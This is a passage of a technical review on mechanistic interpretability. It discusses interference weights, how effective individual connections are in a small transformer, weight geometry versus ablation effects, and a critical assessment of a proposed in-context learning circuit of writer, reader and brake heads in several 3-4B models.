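$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is active, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct result. If the first two are active, they both come out as 0.5 instead of 1. The negative entries in the table are a side effect of fitting three features into two dimensions, and the network would do better without them. A researcher reading the table might wrongly conclude that the network makes each feature suppress the others.

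Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) define interference in two ways in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The −0.5 entries are interference under both definitions, but the definitions can differ on a useful weight that compression has distorted. If the ideal value is 3 and the observed value is 2, the difference is interference under the first definition, but the weight is useful under the second.

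Olah and colleagues found that useful and interference weights overlapped considerably in size in a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, so removing the small weights would not cleanly remove the interference. When they trained a simpler toy network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were similar in both runs but the interference weights were unrelated, which gave a better clue to which were which. They describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

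Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They rewrote its weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model had to predict "E" after "IN". Of all the direct weights from "IN" to the logits, the largest raised the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

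Turner and colleagues scored each connection by its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and by its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when they remove it. They estimate effectiveness as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

where $a$ lists what the connection adds to each logit, $p$ lists the model's output probabilities, and the average is over inputs $x$. A large weight can have little effect if it raises a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely. For example, adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. Adding 0.5 to one with probability 0.3 scores about 0.026, or 130 times as much.

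The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million connections, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. The researchers therefore doubt that better filtering alone would produce a description short enough to read. They think progress depends on finding better units than the tokens and features they used.

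Large weights can also be misleading when they cancel out. One feature in the model responded to new lines in computer code, but its largest positive inputs came from token positions. Another route through the attention heads supplied almost exactly the opposite positional signal, so the two added up to a nearly constant input and position did not explain when the feature became active. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens had more effect, stopping the feature from responding to those tokens.

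For a different feature, which responded to Chinese text, the largest weights did show its function. The size of a weight is therefore some evidence of what a connection does, but researchers need to run the model on real text to find out whether the connection matters. The same applies to the tables that Elhage and colleagues computed from weights, where a surprising entry might reflect a rule the model has learned or might be interference.

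### Comparing weight geometry with ablation

Some researchers study how tightly training has constrained a component's weights, without trying to interpret individual connections. If small random changes to an attention head's weights greatly alter the model's predictions, those weights are tightly constrained, and ablating the head might be expected to have a larger effect.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B predicts the closing bracket in nested strings such as "( [ ] )". They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components, then compared weight geometry with ablation effects for all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

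At the end of training, components whose weights were estimated to be more tightly constrained tended to have larger ablation effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64. To follow the components during training, the researchers used the Fisher trace, which measures the average sensitivity of the model's predictions to small weight changes. Changes in the Fisher trace correlated with changes in ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after the researchers controlled for the model's overall loss and other trends.

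Most of that second correlation came from changes across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components, instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. Changes in a different measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in each component's ablation effect, but that measure recorded how the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, which is close to a small ablation.

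The agreement also depended on the text. The correlation at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified a circuit. None of these measures shows what a component computes. They describe the geometry of the weights, but researchers have to calculate them from the model's predictions on chosen inputs, so they are not independent prior evidence.

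### A proposed circuit for learning labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, propose such a circuit in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion parameters each. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and ends with a new sentence to label. The researchers measured performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

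In their account, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the residual stream at that sentence's label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence, and copy those labels. Readers resemble induction heads, but match the class of a sentence instead of an identical token. This supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that large models use more abstract versions of induction, at least for this task. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards it.

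According to Gao and Gao, the model ignores text that contains no examples by using heads in the early layers to detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy no label. Artificially adding the "repeated label" signal to Qwen raised three readers' attention scores for the matching labels, relative to the first token, by 1.75 to 3.65. A random signal of the same size changed them by at most 0.2.

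To separate the effects of labels from those of classes, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. When they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, 86% of the resulting change in Qwen's answer passed through the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29. When they instead replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the effect passed through the keys. For the eight readers with the sharpest attention, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it by 0.10.

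In the same experiments, patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the exchange of labels exactly. This result is uninformative because, as Gao and Gao prove, it would occur in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the patch replaces everything that could make the outputs differ.

Almost all of the evidence for this circuit comes from interventions and attention patterns. The weights provided little support for the proposed effect of the "repeated label" signal. The cosine between the signal's direction and the readers' query weights had the predicted sign, but it averaged only −0.03, which means the two were almost at right angles. For random directions, the cosine has a typical size of 0.015.

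### How much of the behaviour the named heads reproduce

To test the whole circuit, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt. They did this only at the final position and ran the rest of the prompt normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels, but not how it stores them.

The table shows the change in margin relative to the full model. Symbol labels are words like "foo" and "bar", and rare labels are invented words like "zorp" and "quil". Each random set has the same or nearly the same number of heads as the circuit, taken from the same layers.

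| Model | Heads kept | Symbol labels: circuit, random set | Rare labels: circuit, random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | −0.28, −0.65 | −0.47, −0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 189 | +0.89, −0.64 | +1.26, −0.98 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 122 | +0.87, −0.71 | +1.01, −1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 163 | +0.03, −0.26 | +0.75, −0.71 |

The full Qwen model had a margin of 0.55 on symbol labels and 1.14 on rare ones. Gao and Gao state that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin on both, but the figures in the table work out to $0.27/0.55 = 49\%$ on symbol labels and $0.67/1.14 = 59\%$ on rare ones. When the researchers used average activations as replacements, the heads kept 60% and 77%. The 60% figure is therefore only a rough guide, but the comparison with random sets holds up well. A random set of about the same size lost nearly the whole margin on rare labels, and its margin on symbol labels was negative.

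The 189-head set adds 110 heads that the researchers found by testing prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao describe this circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because it outperforms the full model. But faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues define it, requires the circuit to match the model, and the 189-head set matches it less closely than the 79-head set does. On symbol labels, the larger set's margin differs from the model's by 0.89, and the smaller set's by 0.28. The larger set's margin is more than twice the model's because the set leaves out many heads that reduce the margin, which a complete circuit would include.

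Among the final sets, only Llama's on symbol labels comes close to the full model. The sets are also large, containing 16% of the heads in Qwen, 21% in SmolLM3 and 24% in Llama. The random sets show that the choice of heads matters a great deal, but a circuit with up to a quarter of a model's heads is much less specific than one with a few.

The result depends heavily on the replacement activations. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. They also report an error in an early version of the test, which took replacements from the same sentences with different labels. The error made the 79-head circuit appear to exceed the full model by 0.49 on symbol labels. After correction, the circuit was 0.28 below the full model.

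### Which parts of the account replicate

Gao and Gao tested some of the proposed connections separately. In Qwen, they replaced the outputs of twenty readers with outputs from a prompt in which one sentence had changed class. With rare labels, this produced 60% of the effect of changing the whole prompt, and with symbol labels it produced 57%. The same test gave slightly more than 100% in SmolLM3, and 45% and 53% in Llama. Replacing the outputs of random heads had little effect in SmolLM3 or Llama.

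Other connections did not replicate. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels lowered Qwen's margin on prompts with repeated labels, as the account predicts, but raised SmolLM3's margin by 0.90. In Llama, the heads with the highest ordinary induction scores kept the readers attending to the first token, and removing them improved the margin by about one nat. A high induction score therefore does not guarantee that a head supports in-context learning.

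The account also led to a numerical prediction, which failed. Using prompts with twelve examples, the researchers fitted a formula for how much attention each reader head gives to matching labels. The formula was fairly accurate when each class had only one example. On prompts with eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, well above the 0.07 limit they had set in advance. Each head's total attention to matching labels stayed nearly constant as the number of examples grew, which the formula did not predict.

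Reader and brake heads appeared in Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 189 heads found in Qwen3-4B also worked in its instruction-tuned version, without a new search. On arbitrary labels, removing these heads from the instruction-tuned version did about as much damage as removing every head at the final position.

Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch to find out why a model would need a signal for repeated labels. The signal did not develop when copying a matching label was always correct. They then changed the training data so that copying failed whenever no label had repeated. Four of five models learned this version of the task, and all four developed the signal. Steering with it had only partial effects, which varied between models, but the experiment supports the signal's proposed purpose better than finding the signal in an already trained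 model could.

### Why Gao and Gao give up minimality

No single reader was necessary in Qwen. Removing the most important one lowered the margin by 0.09 nats, and the largest drop from removing any single head was 0.14. Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, about equal to the average margin, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference. Gao and Gao therefore describe the readers and brakes as populations and don't claim that each head is needed. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which removes other heads first, so they haven't shown that the circuit would fail it.

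They argue that a small set of heads could not produce the margin, because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to it. At that limit, a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. But 1.3 nats is how much the margin changes when the new sentence switches class, and that change could come from as few as four heads, because a head whose contribution changes sign can account for up to 0.4 nats. The average margin on the twelve-example prompts was 0.68 nats, which also needs at least four. The limit rules out a single responsible head, but it doesn't explain why there are ninety readers.

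Gao and Gao tested whether there are twenty readers only because each one is weak, in which case strengthening a few should compensate for removing the rest. Removing seventeen lowered the margin on rare labels by 0.89. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced this drop to 0.46, but multiplying them by eight made it worse. They conclude that the removed readers carry information that the remaining three lack, and they leave open why training spread the task across so many heads.
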